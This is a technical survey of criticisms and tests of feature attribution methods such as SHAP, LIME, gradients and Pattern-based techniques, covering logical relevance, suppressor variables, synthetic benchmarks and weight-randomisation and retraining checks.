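Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticise SHAP on logical grounds. As Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) explain in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, they start from sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A set S is sufficient if the output stays the same whenever the features in S keep their actual values:

for every input z, if z_S = x_S, then f(z) = f(x)

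A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would leave a set that no longer guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

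| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. It is 1 when only x₁ is known and 5/4 when only x₂ is known. The SHAP scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0

φ₂ = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4

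The feature that guarantees the output gets a score of zero, while the irrelevant feature receives the entire attribution. Conditional and interventional SHAP give the same scores because the two features are independent.

A feature with a zero score can therefore still affect the output, contrary to what one clinical-trial study assumed. Although x₁ has a zero score, changing it to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3/2. Changing x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, despite its positive score.

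The same thing can happen when the features vary continuously. In another example from Létoffé and colleagues, both features range from −1/2 to 3/2, and the output equals x₁ whenever x₁ is at least 1/2. At (1, 1), raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and changing x₂ alone has no effect. But x₁ gets a SHAP score of 0 and x₂ gets 1/2, because of how the model behaves when x₁ is below 1/2. This model has sudden jumps, but they also construct a continuous one with the same scores.

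An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe a model that outputs 1 only if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. Changing any one of the first three features changes the output to 1, while changing x₄ has no effect. Yet the first three features score about −0.12 each, and x₄ scores 0.17. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such models exist for any number of features from four up. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) contains further proofs of this kind.

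It is less clear how often this happens. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), a search through functions of three and four yes-or-no features led to the conclusion that such problems are "not at all uncommon". The later proofs give only a weak lower bound. For n features, they guarantee at least

2^(2ⁿ⁻² − (n − 2) − 1) − 1

functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. With four features this comes to one function out of 65,536. The true number may be far higher, and Huang and Marques-Silva themselves call their bounds loose. Neither result shows how often the problem affects models that people train on real data.

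"Refutation" is also too strong a word for what the examples establish. In the two-feature table, x₂ is logically irrelevant, but if x₁ changed to 0, the output would rise to 3/2 if x₂ were 1 and fall to −1/2 if x₂ were 0. Someone asking about a change in x₁ needs to know x₂, so it is reasonable to give x₂ some credit. The zero for x₁ is harder to defend. It is the correct average of +1/4 and −1/4, but a user looking at a chart sees only the zero.

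In practice, the user may not even see the exact scores. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* also compares the SHAP software with exact calculations for 3,200 predictions on six small datasets. The software put every pair of features in the right order for only 113 predictions, or 3.5%.

### Scores based on sufficient sets

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the problem on SHAP's choice of v(S), the value of knowing a set of features, and not on Shapley's rule for dividing the total. They propose several replacements for the average output. The simplest is

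v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

Applying Shapley's rule to this function gives a feature a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature table, x₁ now scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

The new scores don't reflect the size of an effect. In the model f = 100x₁ + 0.01x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1, guaranteeing the exact output requires fixing both features. Each therefore scores 1/2, although the effect of x₁ is 10,000 times as large. Létoffé and colleagues let the analyst ignore output changes up to a threshold δ. With δ = 0.1, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. The analyst must then justify the threshold, much as a SHAP user must justify the baseline. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

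The new scores are also hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva had already pointed out that, for one family of logical circuits, a computer can calculate SHAP scores quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A score that always respects relevance is therefore unlikely to have a fast exact algorithm for these circuits.

A newer tool, nuSHAP, approximates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it uses only a sample of inputs to test whether a set of features is sufficient, which makes the test fast but weakens the guarantee. A set automatically counts as sufficient if no other input in the sample has the same values for those features.

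Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. They report "essentially no correlation". This fits the handwritten digits dataset, where the average overlap was 0, but not the iris flower dataset, where it was 0.84. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better unless we assume that one of the two definitions of importance is right.

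### Worst cases and average cases

Bilodeau and colleagues define sensitivity and specificity by the worst model of each kind. A defender of SHAP can reply that nobody uses the worst model. The experiments on trained networks partly answer this objection, and Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for simple polynomials.

A similar calculation shows that the value of x strongly affects how often the sign of the SHAP score matches the direction in which the output moves as x rises. The models have the form f = ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline is the same as before. At x = 0.1, the two match for about 53% of these models, barely better than chance. At x = 0.9, they match for about 82%. Near the middle of the baseline, the score mostly reflects the model's behaviour at other inputs. Further out, the direction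 in which the output moves more often agrees with the sign of the difference between the output and its average.

Another reply is that SHAP was never meant to answer the question the theorem is about. For f(x) = x² at x = 0.1, the score of −0.32 correctly indicates that the output is below average. On van Fraassen's account, this could be part of a good answer to the question of why the model gave this output rather than the average one. It isn't enough for Woodward's condition, because a comparison with an average doesn't give the output for any particular alternative input. Comparing with a single baseline input does give the output for one alternative, but the theorem still applies to questions about smaller changes to the input.

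### Simpler models and positive results

The proof doesn't apply if the class of models is small enough. In a linear model, for example, a user can find a feature's coefficient by dividing its SHAP score by the difference between the feature's value and its average, as long as that difference isn't zero. The coefficient gives the effect of any change in that feature.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general definition. Suppose the user knows only that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. Learning one prediction rules out every model in the class that would have given a different output. Learning the explanation then also rules out models that would have received different scores. The explanation is informative if the models that remain are less complex as a group than those left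 after the prediction alone. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels.

By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even though Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them. A model could follow a straight line overall but have tiny, steep ripples, so its slope at one point would reveal almost nothing about its behavior elsewhere. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties, or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

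These results support the restricted-class reply but also limit its usefulness, because a person can read a shallow decision tree directly and may not need SHAP. For complex models, Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining single inputs is "doomed to fail for fundamental mathematical reasons". That goes somewhat beyond the proofs, because a user usually knows more about a network than that it is differentiable, for instance that it predicts well on thousands of test cases. The proofs don't establish whether ordinary training produces a class of networks simple enough for the scores to be informative.

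Correlated features are hard to rank by importance, even in simple models. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a four-line proof, checked with the software Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose one model relies more on height and an equally accurate one relies more on weight. A faithful ranking must put height first for one model and weight first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. Declaring the two features tied avoids the contradiction. The theorem still allows a ranking to describe one particular model, but it counts against treating that ranking as a discovery about the data.

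Analysts often average each feature's absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and discard features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a model's output may depend on a feature even if its score is zero for every real input. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on artificial inputs, and the effects there can cancel the real ones. The practice becomes safe, however, if the analyst calculates the average over inputs that combine the features' values independently, including combinations that never occur in the data.

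In the two-feature table, all four combinations are possible. The score of x₁ is zero at (1, 1) and (0, 1), 1/2 at (1, 0), and −1/2 at (0, 0). Its average absolute score is 1/4, so an analyst who follows the corrected procedure has no reason to drop it. The average still doesn't show what changing x₁ would do to any one prediction.

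## Tests on data where the informative features are known

In real data, nobody knows for certain which features a correct explanation should credit. Stefan Haufe's group in Berlin has therefore built artificial data in which the researchers decide which features carry information about the target, the outcome the model predicts. On such data, LIME, SHAP and many other methods give substantial scores to features that carry no information about the target.

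### Suppressor variables

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it also uses age.

Suppose healthy people's blood pressure averages 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70, and the disease adds 20 at any age. A reading of 135 suggests the disease in a 30-year-old but is normal for a 70-year-old. The best model therefore subtracts the pressure expected at the patient's age from the reading. SHAP gives a young patient's age a positive score, and a doctor might conclude that young people are at greater risk, even though the disease is equally common at every age.

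Age is a suppressor variable in this example because it carries no information about the disease by itself but removes irrelevant variation from blood pressure.

Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two small examples. In the simpler one, the feature X₂ is independent of the target Y, and the other feature is

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly. Suppose all the variables average zero, and one case has Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so that X₁ = −2. SHAP gives X₁ a score of −2 and X₂ a score of 3. X₂ carries no information about Y, but a reader would take it as strong evidence for a high Y and X₁ as evidence against it.

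Those are the interventional scores, but conditional SHAP does no better here. If Y and X₂ are normally distributed with equal variance, it gives X₁ a score of 0 and X₂, the uninformative feature, a score of 1.

In the second example, Y is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and both features contain noise:

X₁ = Y + H₁, X₂ = H₂

The noise terms H₁ and H₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Because they are correlated, X₂ helps to estimate the noise in X₁. The weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

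w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71 when scaled so that their squares add up to 1. This classifier is right 96.9% of the time. The best classifier that uses X₁ alone is right 86.8% of the time, and one that uses X₂ alone does no better than chance.

With other variances, the weight of X₂ can be more than twice that of X₁. Looking only at the highest-scoring features therefore doesn't solve the problem.

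### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that people who see a feature marked as important assume that it has a real statistical relationship with the target. Haufe and colleagues turn this assumption into a requirement, the statistical association property. An attribution method has the property if, for every feature Xⱼ,

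the method marks Xⱼ as important ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

A method can correctly give an informative feature a score of zero, because a model doesn't have to use every informative feature.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that popular methods give in the second example. SHAP, LIME, gradients and integrated gradients all assign importance to X₂ whenever the noise terms are correlated. LIME does so because its surrogate's weights are roughly proportional to those of the original linear model.

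Two methods that measure a feature's effect on accuracy fail as well. Pixel flipping removes a feature and records how much the error grows. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values among the cases instead. With the variances and correlation above, the scores for the input (1, 1) are:

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
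| Interventional SHAP | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.31 | −0.32 |
| Pixel flipping (rise in squared error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |

Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, also change the suppressor. From the input (1, 0), the shortest path to the decision boundary lowers X₁ by 0.49 and raises X₂ by 0.50. Haufe and colleagues say layer-wise relevance propagation also lacks the property, citing a proof by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues.

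A few methods give X₂ a score of exactly zero. One is FIRM, which measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature's value. Another is a version of the Shapley value that divides up the share of variance the model explains. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of correlations in the training data. That can't be the whole reason, because conditional SHAP also uses the correlations and still fails.

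Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary for three common uses of attribution: finding faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing what to change to get a better outcome. For example, a biologist who tests a suppressor as a possible cause of a disease wastes an experiment. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the property isn't sufficient for any of these uses.

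The property requires only association with the target, so a method can have it and still credit the barometer's reading, which is associated with storms. In both of the small examples, Y helps to produce X₁, and changing X₁ would not change Y, so by Woodward's standard even the informative feature does not explain the target.

Salmon's statistical account leads to yet another conclusion. X₂ is statistically relevant because, once we know X₁, learning X₂ changes the probability of Y. Statisticians call X₁ a collider because both Y and X₂ affect it. Fixing the value of a collider creates an association between its causes, as in the example of the hospital that admitted only people with at least one of two illnesses.

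The property can also be too strict. Suppose two switches are each on or off at random, and a lamp lights only if exactly one of them is on. Neither switch alone is associated with the lamp, since the lamp is lit half the time whether that switch is on or off. A method with the property could not assign importance to either switch, although together they determine whether the lamp is lit.

### Why accuracy tests and simple models don't help

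Researchers commonly test an attribution's faithfulness by removing the features with the highest scores and checking whether the model gets worse. High scores for suppressors pass this test. Deleting X₂ from the second example lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%, so SHAP's score for X₂ counts as faithful.

Retraining the model after the deletion doesn't change this, because 86.8% is also the best that any model can do with X₁ alone. Haufe and colleagues point out that the tests share a weakness with the attribution methods, since both measure the effect of removing a feature without distinguishing whether it gave the model information about the target or only removed noise from another feature.

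The drop in accuracy is real, so the test is correct about the model, but it is not a valid test of whether a feature is related to the target.

Simple models have the same problem. The model in the second example has only two weights, both visible, yet someone who reads the weight of −0.71 as evidence that X₂ is related to Y makes the same mistake as someone who reads a SHAP chart that way. Cynthia Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with interpretable models assumes that people can read the simpler models correctly.

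Limiting the number of features doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation either, because the best model with few features may need a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that such a model leaves fewer features to investigate.

### Whether the scores are right about the model

One reply is that the model does use the suppressor, so the method is right to give it a score. This holds in the simpler example. Raising the number entered for X₂ by 1 while leaving X₁ alone raises the output of X₁ + X₂ by 1, so SHAP's score of 3 correctly gives the effect of changing X₂ from its average of 0 to 3.

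Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on X₂ would not affect the model's output in this example. This is true of the real feature, because X₁ = Y − X₂, so X₁ falls by as much as X₂ rises and their sum stays the same. But changing only the number entered into the model for X₂ would change the output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish between the two, calling the real quantity a feature and the entered number an input.

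A score of zero for X₂ could lead a developer who wants to remove unused features to delete it, which would raise the error rate in the second example from 3.1% to 13.2%. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may need a list of every feature that a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. It is therefore misleading to call the suppressor's score a false positive without adding that it is false as a claim about the target.

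But the reply doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why the model uses the feature. Suppose men and women are equally able, but an employer's aptitude test underrates women. A model that predicts ability from the test result and the applicant's sex will add points for women, which cancels the test's bias. Sex gets a large attribution score, even though the predictions are unrelated to sex. An auditor who deleted sex from the model because of this score would bring the bias back.

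The scores can't warn the auditor, because the same model can arise from very different data. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two separate measurements of Y, the second with its sign reversed:

X₁ = Y + H₁, X₂ = −Y + H₂

If the noise terms are independent and have equal variance, the best weights are 0.71 and −0.71. The classifier with these weights is almost the same as the one in the second example, so SHAP gives almost the same scores. Here, however, X₂ is as informative about Y as X₁.

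Wilming, Budding and colleagues conclude that nobody should analyse a model without considering its training data. That is right when the question is what purpose a feature serves in the model, but the model alone is enough to determine what it would output if an input value changed.

### Benchmarks with images and text

To see how often the problem arises in data more realistic than the two-feature case, Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths. Each dataset had 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. Blobs in the upper left and lower left corners carried information about the image's class. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, had blobs in the upper left and upper right corners. A good classifier could use the upper right corner to subtract the distraction from the upper left.

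The researchers trained linear classifiers, which reached almost perfect accuracy when the signal was strongest. They then measured how well each method's scores separated informative pixels from the rest. Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a larger score than a randomly chosen uninformative one. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

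LIME and the permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and relevance propagation did moderately well, and FIRM came close to 1. Some methods, including relevance propagation, gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distraction, than to the lower left, which held only the signal.

This benchmark tests methods against the statistical association property, so a low score can't show that a method misdescribed a classifier. Wilming, Budding and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to other data, and they recommend that researchers run simulations that resemble their own field before relying on a method.

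Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to harder images and to neural networks. Each dataset had 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with shapes made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. The model had to tell the classes apart in one of four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T-shape in one corner marked one class and an L-shape in the opposite corner marked the other.
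- The multiplicative task used the same shapes and positions, but the shapes changed the strength of the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving task, the shape could appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appeared in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depended on whether the two matched.

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels around a shape can act as suppressors by helping a model estimate the noise within the shape.

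Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model, along with four baselines that ignore the model, such as random scores and a Laplace filter, which detects edges. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving and XOR tasks. The networks classified at least 99.5% of the test images correctly in both tasks, so poor model accuracy doesn't explain the result.

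Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as one would expect if suppressors were the cause. The drop was clearest in the moving task, but some of it may come from fainter shapes. The researchers had adjusted the strength of the shapes so that the models could learn each task, and in the moving task the shapes had a weight of 0.375 on smoothed noise and 0.575 on independent noise. The researchers also warn that the shapes in this task stood out strongly, which is uncommon in real images and helps an edge detector.

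The XOR task also exposes a gap in the theory. Clark and colleagues say the correct pixels in this task are those with a statistical dependency on the class. But each shape is lighter half the time and darker half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Methods score better on the benchmark when they highlight the shapes, which is sensible, but highlighting them would be an error under a strict reading of the statistical association property.

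Networks with different designs but similar accuracy on the same task also produced very different maps, so one network's map is a poor guide to which parts of the images are informative. The attribution methods may not be at fault, since two networks can reach the same answers in different ways.

For a more realistic test, Marta Oliveira and colleagues added artificial lesions to brain scans and studied how pre-training affects explanations. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen used 7,500 of these images, each 128 by 128 pixels, in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). The lesions roughly resemble the bright spots that doctors see in the brain's white matter, and they lack sharp edges. Edge detectors, which do well on Tetris shapes, fail to find the lesions in the examples that Gjølbye and colleagues show.

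Wilming and others have also built a gender-balanced text dataset, where the task is to classify the gender in a text. According to Haufe and colleagues, researchers can use it to measure the correctness of explanations and bias in them.

In a newer experiment, *Feature salience* (2026) added watermarks to photographs of cats and dogs. One set of models was trained on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, which made it a useful clue. For a second set, half of each had one, which made it useless. A third set was trained without watermarks. The paper then tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, on the same images with and without the watermark. The watermark stood out in the attribution maps for every combination of training data and method.

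The researchers conclude that visual prominence drives the scores, whether or not a feature is informative. Their accuracy figures suggest a second explanation. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the models trained without watermarks scored 89.7 on test images without watermarks but only 85.0 when half of the cats and half of the dogs had one. The watermark therefore affected those models' outputs, and a method that highlights it may be describing them correctly. But someone looking only at the map could not tell whether a model had learned to rely on watermarks or was merely disrupted by them.

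### The Pattern methods

Haufe and other neuroimaging researchers proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014. Their method, called Pattern, ignores how much weight the model gives to a feature and measures how the feature varies with the model's output ŷ:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

In the simpler example, ŷ equals Y, so X₁ scores 1 and X₂ scores 0. In the second example, X₁ scores 1.42 and X₂ scores 0. Pattern was also among the best methods in the linear image benchmark, where it came close to perfect separation.

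The remedy can again assign importance to a feature the model ignores, an error that interventional SHAP avoids. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model uses x₁ and ignores its identical copy x₂, but Pattern gives both a score of 1 because both vary with the output in the same way. Pattern is therefore better suited to learning about the data than to describing the model.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of method by keeping only features that an ordinary attribution method highlights and that are also associated with the target. This would exclude the suppressor and the ignored copy, and also the two switches.

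Kindermans and colleagues extended Pattern to deep networks with PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Both did very well on the linear images. However, their maps for single images closely resembled their average map for the whole dataset, which is a serious weakness in a method for explaining individual predictions. In XAI-TRIS, they did best of all in the XOR task, where both shapes are always in the same place, but worse when the shapes moved.

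PatternGAM is a version for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes a term for each pair. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, note that people usually consider these models easy to interpret, although a suppressor can have a steep curve. PatternGAM takes the curve fᵢ from the trained model and fits it to the target again without the other features:

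new curve = bᵢ · fᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ

For a suppressor, bᵢ is close to zero and the new curve is flat. Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods on XAI-TRIS.

They also applied the method to MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, to study predictions of death. Slides about the work, *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (2026), show one feature that was uninformative by itself, although the model's curve for it wasn't flat. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction, so a doctor reading the original curve would have got the relationship backwards. These results suggest that suppressors occur in real medical data, but they can't confirm that PatternGAM is right, because nobody knows the true relationships in that data.

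PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, adapts the idea to single predictions of any model. It has three steps:

1. LIME or a similar method fits a linear surrogate with weights w near the input.
2. The analyst applies the surrogate to real training examples, giving those close to the input more weight.
3. Each feature's score is its covariance with the surrogate's output among those examples, divided by the variance of that output. An optional penalty keeps the scores stable when there are few examples.

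Gjølbye and colleagues test the method on an example with two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance, d. The target is the sign of s₁ · s₂, and the model sees

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The feature x₃ is a suppressor. At the input (1, 2, 0), a linear surrogate that follows the gradient has weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1, so x₃ gets as much weight as x₂ in absolute value. PatternLocal changes the ratio to 2 : 1 : 0.

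Gjølbye and colleagues state that x₃ gets exactly zero for any round neighbourhood, but this holds only if the neighbourhood is very wide, because a narrow one changes the correlations between the features. Suppose the signals and the disturbance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst weights the examples by a bell curve of the same width. The scores of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are then in the ratio of about 0.92 : 0.58 : −0.17. The suppressor's score falls from half that of x₁ to about a fifth. An analyst thus has to choose between making the explanation more local and removing suppressors more thoroughly.

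On the Tetris images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR and moving tasks, except when the shapes moved on smoothed noise, where edge detectors did as well or better. On the brain scans, PatternLocal's highest scores matched the lesions better than LIME's in the examples shown.

The researchers tuned the settings of every method, which made the comparison fair, but they did so using the correct answers, which users don't have for real data. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near the input, and images that line up with one another, as brain scans usually do and holiday photos don't. Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating its maps as suggestive rather than definitive.

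Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one at a time misses what they reveal together. Their alternative keeps the combinations but uses causal knowledge to deal with suppressors. In their main example, a patient has eaten breakfast before a test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. With a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 97% for a patient who ate 30 grams but only 0.2% for one who ate 90 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is sound as a diagnosis but absurd as health advice.

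Cc-Shapley measures how much a feature reveals about Y when someone sets the other features from outside. If someone set the glucose level, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast size (C) would reveal nothing about diabetes (Y) and scores zero. To calculate this, the analyst has to know which features affect which, and generally can't learn that from the training data alone. Even with that knowledge, the glucose reading keeps its positive score, although diabetes raises glucose and not the other way round.

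## Experiments that alter trained models or compare methods

Artificial data can show whether an attribution method credits features that carry no information about the target, but a trained model may use such features anyway. To test attributions against the model itself, researchers scramble its weights, retrain it without the highest-scoring features, or train it to depend on a planted clue. Others run several methods on the same prediction and compare the scores. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and use image classifiers, but several from 2025 and 2026 deal with language models.

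### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change an attribution map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights one layer at a time, from output to input, and compared each new map with the original.

When the network's weights were randomized, gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. So did maps from a combination of Guided BackProp and GradCAM.

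With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several rounds of scrambling, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between that pixel and the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned.

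In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit.

Such maps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the networks' design. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at an edge. Someone who sees a bird's outline in the map may wrongly assume that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

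If a trained network and a random one use different pixels, the same map can't be true of both, so it fails requirement 6 (truth, or a justified idealisation). Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the two networks may well respond to the same pixels. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map could highlight it for both networks. They designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, each image showed two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In their examples, Guided BackProp highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test.

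Yona and Greenfeld concluded that, when done carefully, the check is too weak a basis for choosing between methods. Guided BackProp is still unsafe for ordinary photographs with one object in the middle, because its map of them looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accepted that attributions should depend on the weights but objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change. The usual measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, contains the factor

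(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is close to zero too. A method that produced random scores would therefore get an excellent result.

Some similarity between the maps made before and after randomisation is also correct. When only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still barely respond to the smooth surface of a lake, so a good map gives the lake low scores both times. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer. Randomising a layer in one such network left its outputs clearly correlated with the original ones.

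Binder and colleagues also replaced parts of images with blurred copies and checked how well each method's scores matched the effect on the output. Guided BackProp and several versions of relevance propagation did clearly better than gradients and integrated gradients. A method can therefore do badly in the sanity check and still do better on requirement 3 (answers about interventions) than one that passes.

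Other results are more favourable. In the image tests in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, produced different maps when the model's weights were randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies this check to a newer type of image classifier, and the maps also changed greatly.

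### Removing features and retraining

Some tests delete the highest-scoring features and measure how much accuracy falls. Methods score better on these tests if they credit suppressor variables. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy may also fall merely because the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph with the average colour, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered images still contained most of the useful information.

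Their own test, remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

1. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image.
2. The researchers replace a share of the top pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. They train five new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. They compare the accuracy with the accuracy after random removal. A better ranking should cause a larger drop.

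They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Under the worst possible ranking, the 12 uninformative features are removed first. Accuracy still fell quickly when the model was not retrained, as it would under a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

On three large collections of photographs, removing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or Guided BackProp ranked highest reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random, and often less. These methods also did no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants passed the test easily: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed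 scattered pixels.

These failures do not necessarily show that the attributions violate requirement 1 (relevance). Removing highly ranked pixels should make a difference to the network that produced the attributions, but the experiment tests a retrained network. Suppose the original network uses only x₁, and x₂ carries the same information. Without x₁, the retrained network can use x₂ and stay just as accurate, which makes a correct attribution to x₁ look wrong. Hooker and colleagues removed different shares of the pixels partly because they recognised this problem with redundant features.

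*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the removed region can also reveal an image's class. If a method finds every pixel of a bird, the new network receives a bird-shaped grey patch and may learn to recognise it. An excellent ranking would then score poorly. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a remedy that fills the removed region with noisy estimated values so that the network cannot use its shape.

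*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that researchers have also applied remove-and-retrain to text, graphs and time series. Sarpong and Commey still count it among the more defensible tests, although it requires training many networks. It mainly shows which pixels carry information that a new network can't get from other pixels, so it reveals more about the data than about the original model.

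### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can be more certain about which feature a model uses if they make sure that no other feature predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly labelled photographs of similar bird species. They then altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. The birds themselves gave no information about the labels, so a network with an accuracy above 95% had to be using the alteration. About 70 of their 100 networks reached that level.

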